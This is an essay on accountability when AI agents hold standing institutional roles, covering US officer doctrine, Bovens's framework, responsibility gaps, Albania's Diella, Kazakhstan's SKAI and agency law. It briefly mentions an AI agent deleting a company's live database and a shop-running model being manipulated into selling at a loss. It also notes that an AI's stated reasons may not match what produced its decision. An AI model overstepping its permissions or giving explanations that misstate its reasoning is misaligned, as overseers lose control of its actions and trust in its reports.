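# Accountability when AI agents hold standing roles in institutions

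## What a standing role is and how it makes its holder answerable

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum (such as a court, board, parliament or manager) that can question the conduct, judge it and impose consequences. Institutions get much of their accountability from the positions they create. A tax inspector or company director holds a post that existed before them and will outlast them. The post comes with powers, duties and a superior, and its holder can lose it. Companies and governments have begun to fill such posts with AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with limited human involvement. Albania has an AI minister and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has an AI board member, though most of the posts are less senior. The people who wrote the rules for these posts assumed a human holder who could attend a hearing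 and would want to keep the job.

### Roles and errands

A standing role is a continuing position with defined powers and duties that outlasts any single task and any single holder. The role-holder is whoever or whatever performs its work. American courts have had to distinguish such positions from temporary engagements because the US Constitution specifies who may appoint "officers of the United States" but not who may hire everyone else.

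The older half of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Germaine* (1879). The Commissioner of Pensions had appointed Germaine, a surgeon, to examine pension claimants at two dollars an examination. Prosecutors in Maine charged him with extorting fees from pensioners, under an 1825 statute that punished officers who extorted money under colour of their office. The Court held that he was not an officer, so the statute did not apply to him even if he had extorted the fees. It based this partly on who had appointed him and partly on his work. An office implies tenure, duration, pay and duties, and the duties must be continuing and permanent. Germaine might make fifty examinations in a year or none. He gave no bond and, as far as the Court knew, took no oath, and if he refused to come he lost only his fee.

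An office requires authority as well as duration, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018) shows. The Commission, which polices US financial markets, had five in-house judges whom its staff had picked. One of them fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life over the way he sold a retirement strategy. The Court held that these judges were officers because they held a continuing position established by law and exercised "significant authority" by taking testimony, ruling on evidence and enforcing their orders. If the Commission chose not to review a judge's decision, that decision became the Commission's own. Lucia won a new hearing before someone else. Lawyers on both sides urged the Court to define significant authority further, and one proposed the power to bind the government or private parties in one's own name,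 but the Court declined.

A benefits caseworker would probably count as an employee under this test, and the test doesn't cover a private company's analyst. But continuity and authority are a good way to tell a standing role from a one-off task in any institution. An AI agent that summarises one medical file on request resembles the surgeon, while one that decides every disability review in a region, month after month, with decisions that take effect unless somebody intervenes, looks much more like the judge in Lucia's case.

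### What AI agents do now

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots. An agent takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan, and carries it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other software. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials says that people set the goal and the boundaries but don't direct each step.

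The evaluation nonprofit METR tries to measure how long a task such a system can complete. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In METR's original results, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, where software can check the answer. Newsroom America also reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. A disability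 review involves both kinds of work, because it is easy to check whether a form arrived on time but hard to check whether the claimant could hold down a job.

Institutions are already using AI without waiting for the judgement. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency, which supplies the US armed forces, already had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously in September 2026. American states use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026). The federal government is trying out AI interviewers on applicants for its own technology jobs, according to *US government to use AI virtual agents* (The Jerusalem Post). Counts like these are little guide to authority. A system that sorts permit applications and one that refuses them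 each add one to the count, but only the second has much of a role in the *Lucia* sense.

### A caseworker's mistake

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis cannot work and lives on a monthly disability payment. The agency that pays her reviews each case every two years. She returns her review form on time with a letter from her neurologist, but the mail room scans the letter into another claimant's file. The caseworker finds a form without medical evidence. The agency's rules require him to ask for whatever is missing, but he ends the payments without asking, and she falls behind on her rent.

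When the caseworker is human, his name is on the notice. A team leader reads a sample of his decisions and knows that he gets careless near the end of the month. If the claimant appeals, the caseworker can tell the tribunal what he saw in the file and why he did not ask for the letter. The agency can retrain him, warn him or dismiss him.

Suppose that an AI agent holds the role. The agency is the deployer, which puts the agent to work, and a software company is the provider, which developed the agent or its underlying model. The agent handles reviews for the whole region. It receives the same incomplete file, also fails to ask for the letter, and ends the payments. The notice carries only the agency's name. A team leader nominally oversees several hundred of the agent's decisions a day. By the time the appeal comes up, the provider has replaced the model with a newer one.

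Charles Burke (2026), in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, draws much the same contrast. Burke, a British civil servant, recalls a 1979 IBM training manual's rule that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. He argues that when agents assess eligibility for public services, outcomes emerge from how people set, calibrate and monitor the system's goals, and there may be no single decision to challenge. His worry applies better to patterns of decisions than to single cases. The claimant has a notice she can challenge, but she cannot see whether the same fault has ended two hundred other people's payments.

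### Accountability step by step

To identify what went missing between the two versions, we need a definition of accountability with distinct parts. The most useful one comes from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the European Union, where people often complained of an "accountability deficit" but few could say exactly what was lacking. He therefore set aside the broad sense of accountability, which means little more than good governance, and described a relationship whose presence or absence we can check.

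Accountability requires an actor and a forum. The actor can be an individual or a whole organisation. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not be the body that gave the actor its powers; a court, for example, can judge the conduct of a caseworker it did not hire. The actor must be obliged to come forward and to explain and justify its conduct as well as report it. This obligation can be formal, or informal like a politician's obligation to appear at a press conference. The forum must be able to question the actor, including about whether its explanation is adequate. It can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

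That last element is contested. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they actually be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because in many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still gets people their money back. The consequences may also come from somewhere other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

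The human caseworker fits this scheme easily. He has at least two forums, his team leader and the tribunal, and he could lose his job. The AI agent fits it only in part. It can produce an explanation and respond to questions, but it is hard to name any consequence that it "may face" in the sense Bovens intends. Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation, so the agency can take the AI agent's place before the tribunal. Whether this replaces what the human caseworker provided depends on the function.

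Transparency is a means to accountability and is easy to mistake for it. Open records give a forum information, but Bovens points out that they do not ensure that any particular forum will examine them. Two of the principles that Samantha Cressman (2026) sets out for state and local agencies in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* have the same limit. They are an accessible audit trail and clear oversight and ownership of each agent. With both in place, a tribunal would know what happened and whom to call, but somebody must still have the power to call them.

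### Blame, and the gap that Matthias found

Responsibility here concerns who deserves blame or praise, while liability concerns who must pay. A company can owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a person can deserve blame for cruelty that creates no legal liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse the two, and that a narrow focus on who must compensate whom draws attention away from answerability.

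Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument about AI and blame in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual how it will behave, and an operator who uses it within that specification takes over control and therefore responsibility. For example, the user is at fault if a candle burns down the house, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

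Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts itself to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It may even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but a system that learns by trial and error must make errors on the way. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed because no one had enough control over the machine. Matthias rejects having a human check every decision as a remedy. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were available for every diagnosis. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture reached a similar conclusion on budget grounds, as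 Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

The size of the gap depends on how far back one looks for someone to blame. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, go much further. They argue that when an agent deletes a company's live database, humans defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. This seems right for the benefits agent if the agency switched it on without testing it on incomplete files, but it is less persuasive if the agency tested it on thousands of them and the failure never showed up. Even so, Medsker and Virmani do not think blame is easy to place, since no single actor controlled every step.

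### Four ways to avoid answering

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different problem in 1996, when most software still followed the instructions its programmers had written. She wrote about people who could answer for a computer's effects and the arrangements that let them avoid doing so. She named four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) re-examined for machine learning.

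"Many hands" is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. In the benefits case, these people include the mail-room clerk, the agency's buyers, the provider's engineers and the team leader. "Bugs" refers to the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, so that a wrongful termination of benefits seems to be no one's fault. The "computer as scapegoat" is the excuse a clerk makes by saying that the system closed the case. Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" has made this excuse more respectable. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant use the word for a capacity to give oneself moral law. A listener who confuses the two meanings may stop inquiring once told that "the agent acted autonomously". The remaining barrier, "ownership without liability", is the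 position of a software company that keeps all the rights in its product and disclaims responsibility for the harm it causes.

These barriers can produce an accountability gap, in which nobody serves a function of accountability that a human role-holder would have served. Such a gap can exist even when it is clear who is to blame. Suppose a manager's emails prove that she told the agent to stop asking for missing evidence because she wanted to clear a backlog. If the tribunal can review only the notice, and cannot summon the manager or demand her emails, nobody gives the claimant reasons or faces consequences.

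The reverse is also possible. Suppose the agency tested the agent thoroughly and no reasonable person would have foreseen the error. Nobody deserves blame, but the agency can still appear before the tribunal, explain what went wrong, pay the arrears and fix the fault, and the minister can take questions about it in parliament. Ministers often answer for things they did not do and could not have prevented. So the claimant can have a forum even if Matthias's puzzle remains unsolved, and solving it would not by itself give her one.

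### The legal vocabulary

In law, a principal is the person on whose behalf, and under whose control, another acts. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for a principal. Kolt uses the standard American definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. That definition requires both sides to assent to the arrangement, so an AI agent is not a legal agent merely because it is called an agent. A third party is someone who deals with, or is harmed by, a person or system acting for a principal, such as the claimant in the benefits case.

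Attribution is the legal step that treats one actor's actions or knowledge as another's. When the caseworker ends the payments, the law treats the agency as having ended them. Knowledge can be attributed in the same way. The claimant will want to argue that the agency had her neurologist's letter all along, even though the caseworker never saw it. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone with power over another's interests to use that power loyally and carefully for the other's benefit. Company directors owe one to their company. A caseworker's duties of loyalty and care come mostly from employment and public law, but they serve a similar purpose.

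A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. An AI agent is at present neither, though supporters of electronic personhood would make it a legal person. Germaine escaped an extortion charge because the statute covered officers and he was not one. Similarly, the duties that the law imposes on persons do not apply to an AI agent, because it is not a person.

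### What the human caseworker was doing all along

Bovens's elements and the legal terms together give eight functions that a human role-holder serves, mostly without anyone noticing. One function can fail while others work. For example, an agency might keep excellent records of its AI agent but have no one supervising it, or pay compensation promptly but never give a reason.

| Function | The human caseworker | The AI agent in his place |
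|---|---|---|
| Being eligible | He met the hiring rules and accepted an appointment. | The agency signed a contract with the provider. |
| Having acts attributed | His decision counts as the agency's. | The agency's name is on the notice, but no person made the decision. |
| Owing loyalty and care | He had a duty to ask for the missing letter. | It had instructions to ask, and owed no legal duty to anyone. |
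| Giving reasons | He can tell the tribunal what he saw and thought. | It can generate an explanation, which may not match what produced the decision. |
| Being supervised | His team leader reads a sample and knows his habits. | One team leader faces several hundred decisions a day. |
| Refusing and reporting | He could refuse an order to stop asking for evidence, and could tell an auditor about it. | It may or may not decline, depending on its training, and the agency has given it no one to tell. |
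| Staying identifiable | The man at the hearing is the man who decided. | The provider has since replaced the model. |
| Bearing consequences | He can lose pay, reputation or the job. | The agency can switch it off, and it has no pay to lose. |

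## Who may be appointed: rules that reserve roles for human beings

Eligibility rules determine who may hold a standing role, and therefore what kind of actor will later answer to a forum. For example, a shareholder who thinks a company's directors sold a factory too cheaply can find their names in the minutes, question them at the general meeting, sue them, and vote for other people next time. She can do this because the law reserved those seats for people who could appear, explain themselves, and had something to lose. The simplest way to reserve seats for such people is to require every holder to be a natural person.

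Other eligibility tests implicitly assume a human candidate. *Board of Directors*, published by Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, lists criteria that include senior management experience, business reputation and freedom from conflicts of interest. A human candidate's good reputation is informative partly because she spent years earning it and would hate to lose it. A newly installed AI agent has no such reputation to lose, though its provider may have one.

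### What company law requires

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law requires directors to be natural persons, as Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, notes in arguing for reform. Directors make a company's largest decisions together and oversee the people who run it. Those people are its officers, such as the president and the treasurer. (These are officers in the company-law sense, and the constitutional test in *Germaine* and *Lucia* does not apply to them.)

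Rules about company officers vary more. Nevada requires all officers to be natural persons (NRS 78.130(3)). California has no such express requirement, and Bishop (2023) concludes in *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?* that a "President AI" is perhaps possible there but impossible in Nevada. Bishop points to section 312 of the California Corporations Code, which allows "the same person" to hold several offices, and section 18, which provides that "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so "person" might cover things that the legislature did not list.

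The California argument is weak, because a corporation can own property, owe duties and be sued, and software can do none of these. But the question matters more for officers than one would expect from the attention paid to boards, because a president may be able to sign a contract alone, whereas a director has one vote among several.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is an individual, according to *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), a paper from the International Bar Association. Other companies can serve as directors alongside that person. A corporate director can hold duties and pay damages, and it must have a human director of its own, so the chain of directors eventually leads to a person. An AI agent in the same seat has no such connection to a person unless someone establishes one.

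### Albania's minister without an office

Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister, dated 12 September, made Rama responsible for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister. But the 16-member cabinet that Begaj approved on 15 September did not include Diella. Three days later Rama had a video played in parliament in which an avatar in traditional dress told members that it was not human but was constitutional. Opposition members walked out.

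Lawyers objected at once. DW reported that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj argued that, under the constitution, a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, said that as far as he could tell, Diella was still a chatbot that gave simple answers, and nobody outside the government knew what data it relied on or who maintained it.

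Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the article about the virtual minister in decree no. 331, which appointed Rama, and one sentence of decree no. 333, which appointed the cabinet. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request.

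The Court began with the principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, or for responsibility and accountability. It said that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The Court derived this from the rule of law, and noted that it had never before ruled on AI. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) contains the Court's full announcement.

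The Court then found that it had no jurisdiction under any of the three possible grounds in Article 131 of the constitution. It may review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but the disputed wording affected one individual, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures. It may settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the 39 members could not bring one because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it. It may also review the eligibility and appointment of constitutional officials, including ministers, but it found no actual official to review, whatever term the decrees used.

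The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court as describing the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The rules on eligibility, incompatible posts and verifying an election therefore do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The Court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

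The challengers thought that Diella's appointment was unlawful because a minister must be a natural person. The majority concluded from the same rule that Diella was a program called a minister and had never been appointed, so the Court had nothing to review. The Court could have reviewed the appointment of a human minister who broke the eligibility rules.

This is why the decrees can stand even though the "minister" has no office. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that they remain in force, but on the Court's reading the disputed wording has legal effect only on Rama and gives Diella no powers. If a procurement body rejected a bid solely because of Diella's output, the losing bidder could cite the Court's principle and ask which competent official had made the decision. That argument is untested because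 the Court had no tender before it.

The result is better for accountability than the challengers feared. Parliament can question Rama about Diella, and he cannot blame it as a cabinet colleague, because the Court has found that it is not one. But responsibility for a system's "functioning" only loosely covers any one contract. A prime minister can answer for the choice to use the software, and perhaps for a scandal, but is unlikely to know why it marked down a particular road-builder.

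The government has continued to promote AI in public procurement. The day after the reasons appeared, Rama said in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later, 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reported that "Minister Diella" had presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. If Albania achieves Rama's aim, it will be hard to say that the software only processes data for somebody else's decision.

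### Kazakhstan's digital director

Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, railways and telecommunications. On 26 September 2025 the government, as sole shareholder, elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) describes SKAI as an independent digital member with voting rights. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model, and the fund has loaded it with the board's decisions from 2008 onward.

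At its first board meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Other board members asked about the efficiency of the fund's projects, and the head of its management board answered them. Presenting figures, as SKAI did at this meeting, is closer to the work of a finance department than to that of an independent director, who is there to question them.

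Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons to be members of a board of directors. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, looked for a legal argument that would exempt the fund from this rule and found none. A special statute governs the fund, but the general company law applies unless that statute provides otherwise. When an association of minority shareholders asked about SKAI, the fund cited an article of the special statute under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov points out that this article specifies who elects the board but not who may be elected. If it displaced the natural-person rule, the government could presumably also appoint a company to the board, which ordinary Kazakh company law does not allow.

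Even if nobody contests the appointment, the board must still make valid decisions, and many of its procedures are written for directors who can physically sign documents. Kazakh boards can vote by ballot without meeting, but the vote is valid only if the ballots that arrive in time make up a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Ospanov asks how SKAI would cast a ballot, whether somebody else would sign it, and whether it would count towards the quorum.

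These questions have probably already come up in practice. The fund's board met 21 times in 2025, and 16 of those meetings were absentee votes, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined. Only five meetings all year were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been an absentee vote, and somebody presumably submitted its ballot.

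That person is in an awkward position because the company law forbids directors to delegate their functions to anyone else. An employee who signs only after deciding that SKAI's recommendation makes sense has exercised a director's judgement without being a director. If the employee signs whatever comes out, the vote has been cast by software, which the law does not accept as a director. Ospanov does not call this delegation, but warns that a court could see it that way.

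Whether SKAI counts as a board member would matter when a quorum or a majority depends on its vote. The board has eight members if SKAI counts and seven if it doesn't. Suppose that a quorum is half the members, and that three humans and SKAI return their ballots. Four out of eight is a quorum, but without SKAI only three out of seven have voted and the decision is void. Or suppose that one human is absent and the other six split evenly on whether to issue a bond. SKAI's vote gives one side a four-to-three majority that it would otherwise lack. When the humans all agree, as boards often do, SKAI's vote changes nothing and people have little reason to question it.

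Public documents show that SKAI is a board member, but they don't make clear what kind of vote it has or whether that vote would decide anything. In late 2025 the fund and the government both described a member with voting rights, and Ospanov reports that the fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. The description had softened by June 2026, when the fund's railway subsidiary filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and decision-making, and does not mention a vote. The fund's own list includes SKAI among the eight members of the board but not among the four independent directors. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, informed investors in spring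 2026 that the board consisted of "eight people", a total that included SKAI.

Samruk-Kazyna was probably right not to count SKAI as an independent director. Independent directors are supposed to be separate from management. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund also uses the name SKAI for AI assistants that it is deploying in personnel, industrial safety and other areas. Human directors must declare any conflict of interest and abstain. If the board had to approve a deal with Kazakhtelecom, someone would have to decide whether those rules applied to SKAI.

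A natural-person rule guarantees a human role-holder only if someone with a reason to object can get a court to apply it, and in SKAI's case hardly anyone can. Ospanov explains that, under the company law, a board decision may be challenged in court by a director who missed the meeting or voted against it, or by a shareholder if the decision harmed the shareholder's or the company's rights or interests. The only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and can also dismiss any director early. People who buy the fund's bonds have no such right. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund's group to consider getting written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in. Similarly, in the Albanian case, the members of parliament who objected to Diella were not entitled to bring a dispute between state powers.

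The government may soon have to decide what SKAI is. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for excessive bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors, and gave the government a month to prepare a reform package. He also called for more use of artificial intelligence. Either amending Article 54 or dropping the pilot would fit that programme.

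### A seat without a vote

International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, avoided this problem in early 2024 by appointing Aiden Insight, a system developed by the technology company G42, as a non-voting board observer. Aiden follows the board's discussions, analyses data and risks, and offers recommendations. It does not count toward a quorum, and only humans vote, so if a deal that Aiden recommended loses money, the shareholders know who approved it.

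Bana and Julka report that Lloyds Banking Group has become the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to pilot an AI system in its board's work. They argue that an AI system may inform a board, but that the duties of care and loyalty stay with the human directors, who must choose, test and challenge the systems they use.

An observer can still have a great deal of influence. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. According to *AI Judgment Rules* (2024), the law requires board members to own their decisions. A director who follows a recommendation she can't assess owns her decision only formally. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that opaque systems make it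 impossible for outsiders to judge whether directors acted responsibly. That seems too strong, because a court can still ask what a director read, what she asked and whether she ever disagreed with the software. But if the minutes record only that the board accepted Aiden's recommendation, the court will have little to examine.

### The case for AI directors

Some legal writers think the natural-person rule should be abolished. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, proposes letting American corporations appoint AI directors alongside human ones, and organisations as well. Daeenabi argues that AI directors could do things humans cannot, that the usual justifications for the rule fail, and that giving corporations the choice would better suit American ideals such as freedom of contract. Kelley also wants AI to sit on boards alongside humans and have full decision-making authority.

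The claim about ability is easy to believe, but a board can get the same help from an AI system that observes without voting. Boards depend on managers for most of what they know about the company, although managers are the people they are supposed to oversee. An AI system could read every old board paper, compare it with market data and competitors' filings, and notice that this year's forecast contradicts last year's, which no part-time director has time to do. In an experiment that Bana and Julka describe, researchers brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. It was most useful for slowing the executives down and making them consider alternatives, which didn't require a vote, and it depended on people who were willing to engage with it critically.

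A better argument for giving the system a vote is that boards can ignore advice. An observer can warn about the same loan at six meetings in a row without effect, whereas a director's dissent is counted in the vote. But a company can get much of this advantage without giving the system a vote if it requires the board to record its reasons in the minutes whenever it rejects the system's recommendation. The power to decide then stays with people who can be asked about those reasons later.

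Some justifications for requiring directors to be human are weaker than others. Removal is no reason to exclude an AI director, since shareholders can switch it off without a payoff or a feud. Questioning is harder to judge. An AI agent will answer questions about any document at any hour, more patiently than most directors, but its answers may not match what produced its vote. The rule still has some justification when it comes to consequences, because an AI director has no money, career or reputation to lose. This argument has limits, since insurers and companies usually pay when human directors are found liable. Still, a human director knows that she will struggle to get another board seat if her company collapses through her carelessness.

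Daeenabi draws a helpful comparison with organisations that serve as directors. Where the law allows this, a board member need not be human, but the non-human members it accepts can hold duties and assets and have people behind them. The Albanian court looked for much the same features when it asked whether Diella might be a ministry, and found none. The comparison therefore supports admitting a company that uses an AI agent to decide how to vote, but gives much less support to admitting the AI agent itself.

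Reformers can reply that the other directors would still be human, so there would always be someone to sue. This argument, which is roughly the British position, works when the AI system's vote makes no difference. It works less well in the four-to-three vote on the bond. Each of the three humans who voted in favour could truthfully tell a court that the human directors had split evenly and that the AI system had cast the deciding vote.

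The freedom-of-contract argument is strongest for small firms. If three siblings own a bakery and all want an AI director, the natural-person rule protects them from very little. But a company's decisions also affect lenders, employees and people who buy its shares years later, none of whom agreed to the arrangement. Lenders can demand a higher interest rate or the kind of guarantee that Ospanov recommends, but a warehouse worker whose pension depends on the board's judgement can't demand similar protection. The natural-person rule gives outsiders someone to pursue without making each of them bargain for it. If the rule were optional, they would need some substitute, such as compulsory insurance.

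Kelley also examines three ways to bring AI into boards before any reform. One is a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to act in another's place. A human director would keep the seat and answer for votes that the software chose. Another is a corporate "wrapper", a company set up around the AI system. A claimant could sue the wrapper, though it might have no money to pay damages. The wrapper could not be a director in Delaware, because section 141(b) excludes companies as well as software. The third is a bylaw that delegates decisions to the AI system. Bana and Julka doubt that most legal systems allow boards to give away their core authority like this. If Delaware's courts did allow it, a company could comply with section 141(b) by keeping a full board of human directors, but leave them with little to do.

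## Whose act it is: agency law and the acts of an AI role-holder

Eligibility rules do not stop software from placing an order or rejecting a job applicant. When an AI agent in a standing role does something like this, a court may have to decide whose act it was. In common-law countries, courts answer that question for human role-holders mostly by applying agency law, which determines when a legal agent's acts bind the principal. American judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency for these rules, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of those relevant here.

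Suppose a hospital has a purchasing manager who may order supplies costing up to $20,000. Her emails carry the hospital's name and her title. When she orders surgical gloves, the hospital owes the money and she doesn't. Then the hospital gives her job to an AI agent, with the same title, mailbox and spending limit. The glove supplier will almost certainly still get paid, but the legal reasoning is different, and in harder cases it produces a different result.

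### Consent, control and computer programs

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, a legal agent and its principal must both assent to the relationship, and the principal must control the agent. The AI agent meets much of this definition. The hospital plainly wants it to act, and can give it new instructions or switch it off. But the AI agent cannot give its assent. It can generate the words "I accept", but a legal agent's acceptance matters because it brings duties, and software cannot owe any.

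The Restatement also expressly excludes software. Only legal persons can be principals or agents, and under an official comment a computer program can be neither. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals fall into the same class, and the notes to the comment cite a case in which a court treated a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. On this view, the hospital uses its AI agent to order gloves, much as it once used a fax machine.

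The comment describes programs "at present", and Powell thinks its drafters had in mind only software that follows fixed instructions, and argues that systems that cope with unexpected events should therefore count as persons. But the article the drafters relied on gave several reasons for excluding a programmed machine: it owes no duties, cannot be sued, has no interests of its own, and only follows its programming. Better AI has mainly weakened the last of these reasons, since a model that can run a purchasing department still cannot be sued.

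Treating software as an instrument suits people who make contracts with its user. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, point to two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act, which recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review at the time. In their view, the intent a contract needs comes from the decision to deploy the system. However, the E-SIGN Act requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act therefore removes an objection to contracts made by machines but leaves attribution to other law.

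### Authority before and after the act

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells her to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but she could reasonably believe he would approve.

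The part of this test that concerns instructions is easier to apply to an AI agent than to the assistant, because the hospital's instructions are probably in writing, whereas few people record what they tell an assistant. The test also requires the agent to have a belief, and Kolt notes that what an AI agent believes is both hard to determine and controversial. A court could drop the belief requirement and ask only how a reasonable purchasing manager would have understood the instructions. This would give the right result for most orders, but it would change the doctrine.

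If the AI agent orders a $90,000 ultrasound machine, well above its limit, it acts without actual authority. If the human manager had done this, her apparent authority could still bind the hospital. The supplier would have to show that it reasonably believed she could place the order and that this belief was traceable to something the hospital had done, such as giving her the title. Apparent authority fits an AI agent better than any other doctrine of attribution because it depends on the hospital's conduct and the supplier's beliefs, not on the agent's state of mind. Its definition also covers "an agent or other actor".

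Contract law supports the same conclusion. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. The law is less settled on what a supplier may reasonably believe about software. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which people persuaded a model running a small office shop to sell items at a loss. A supplier who similarly persuaded the hospital's AI agent to buy the ultrasound machine could hardly claim to have trusted the agent's authority.

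Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the hospital cuts the agent's limit to $5,000 without telling anyone outside, larger orders will still bind the hospital for as long as suppliers reasonably believe that nothing has changed. This is true even if the hospital replaces the model behind the same email address.

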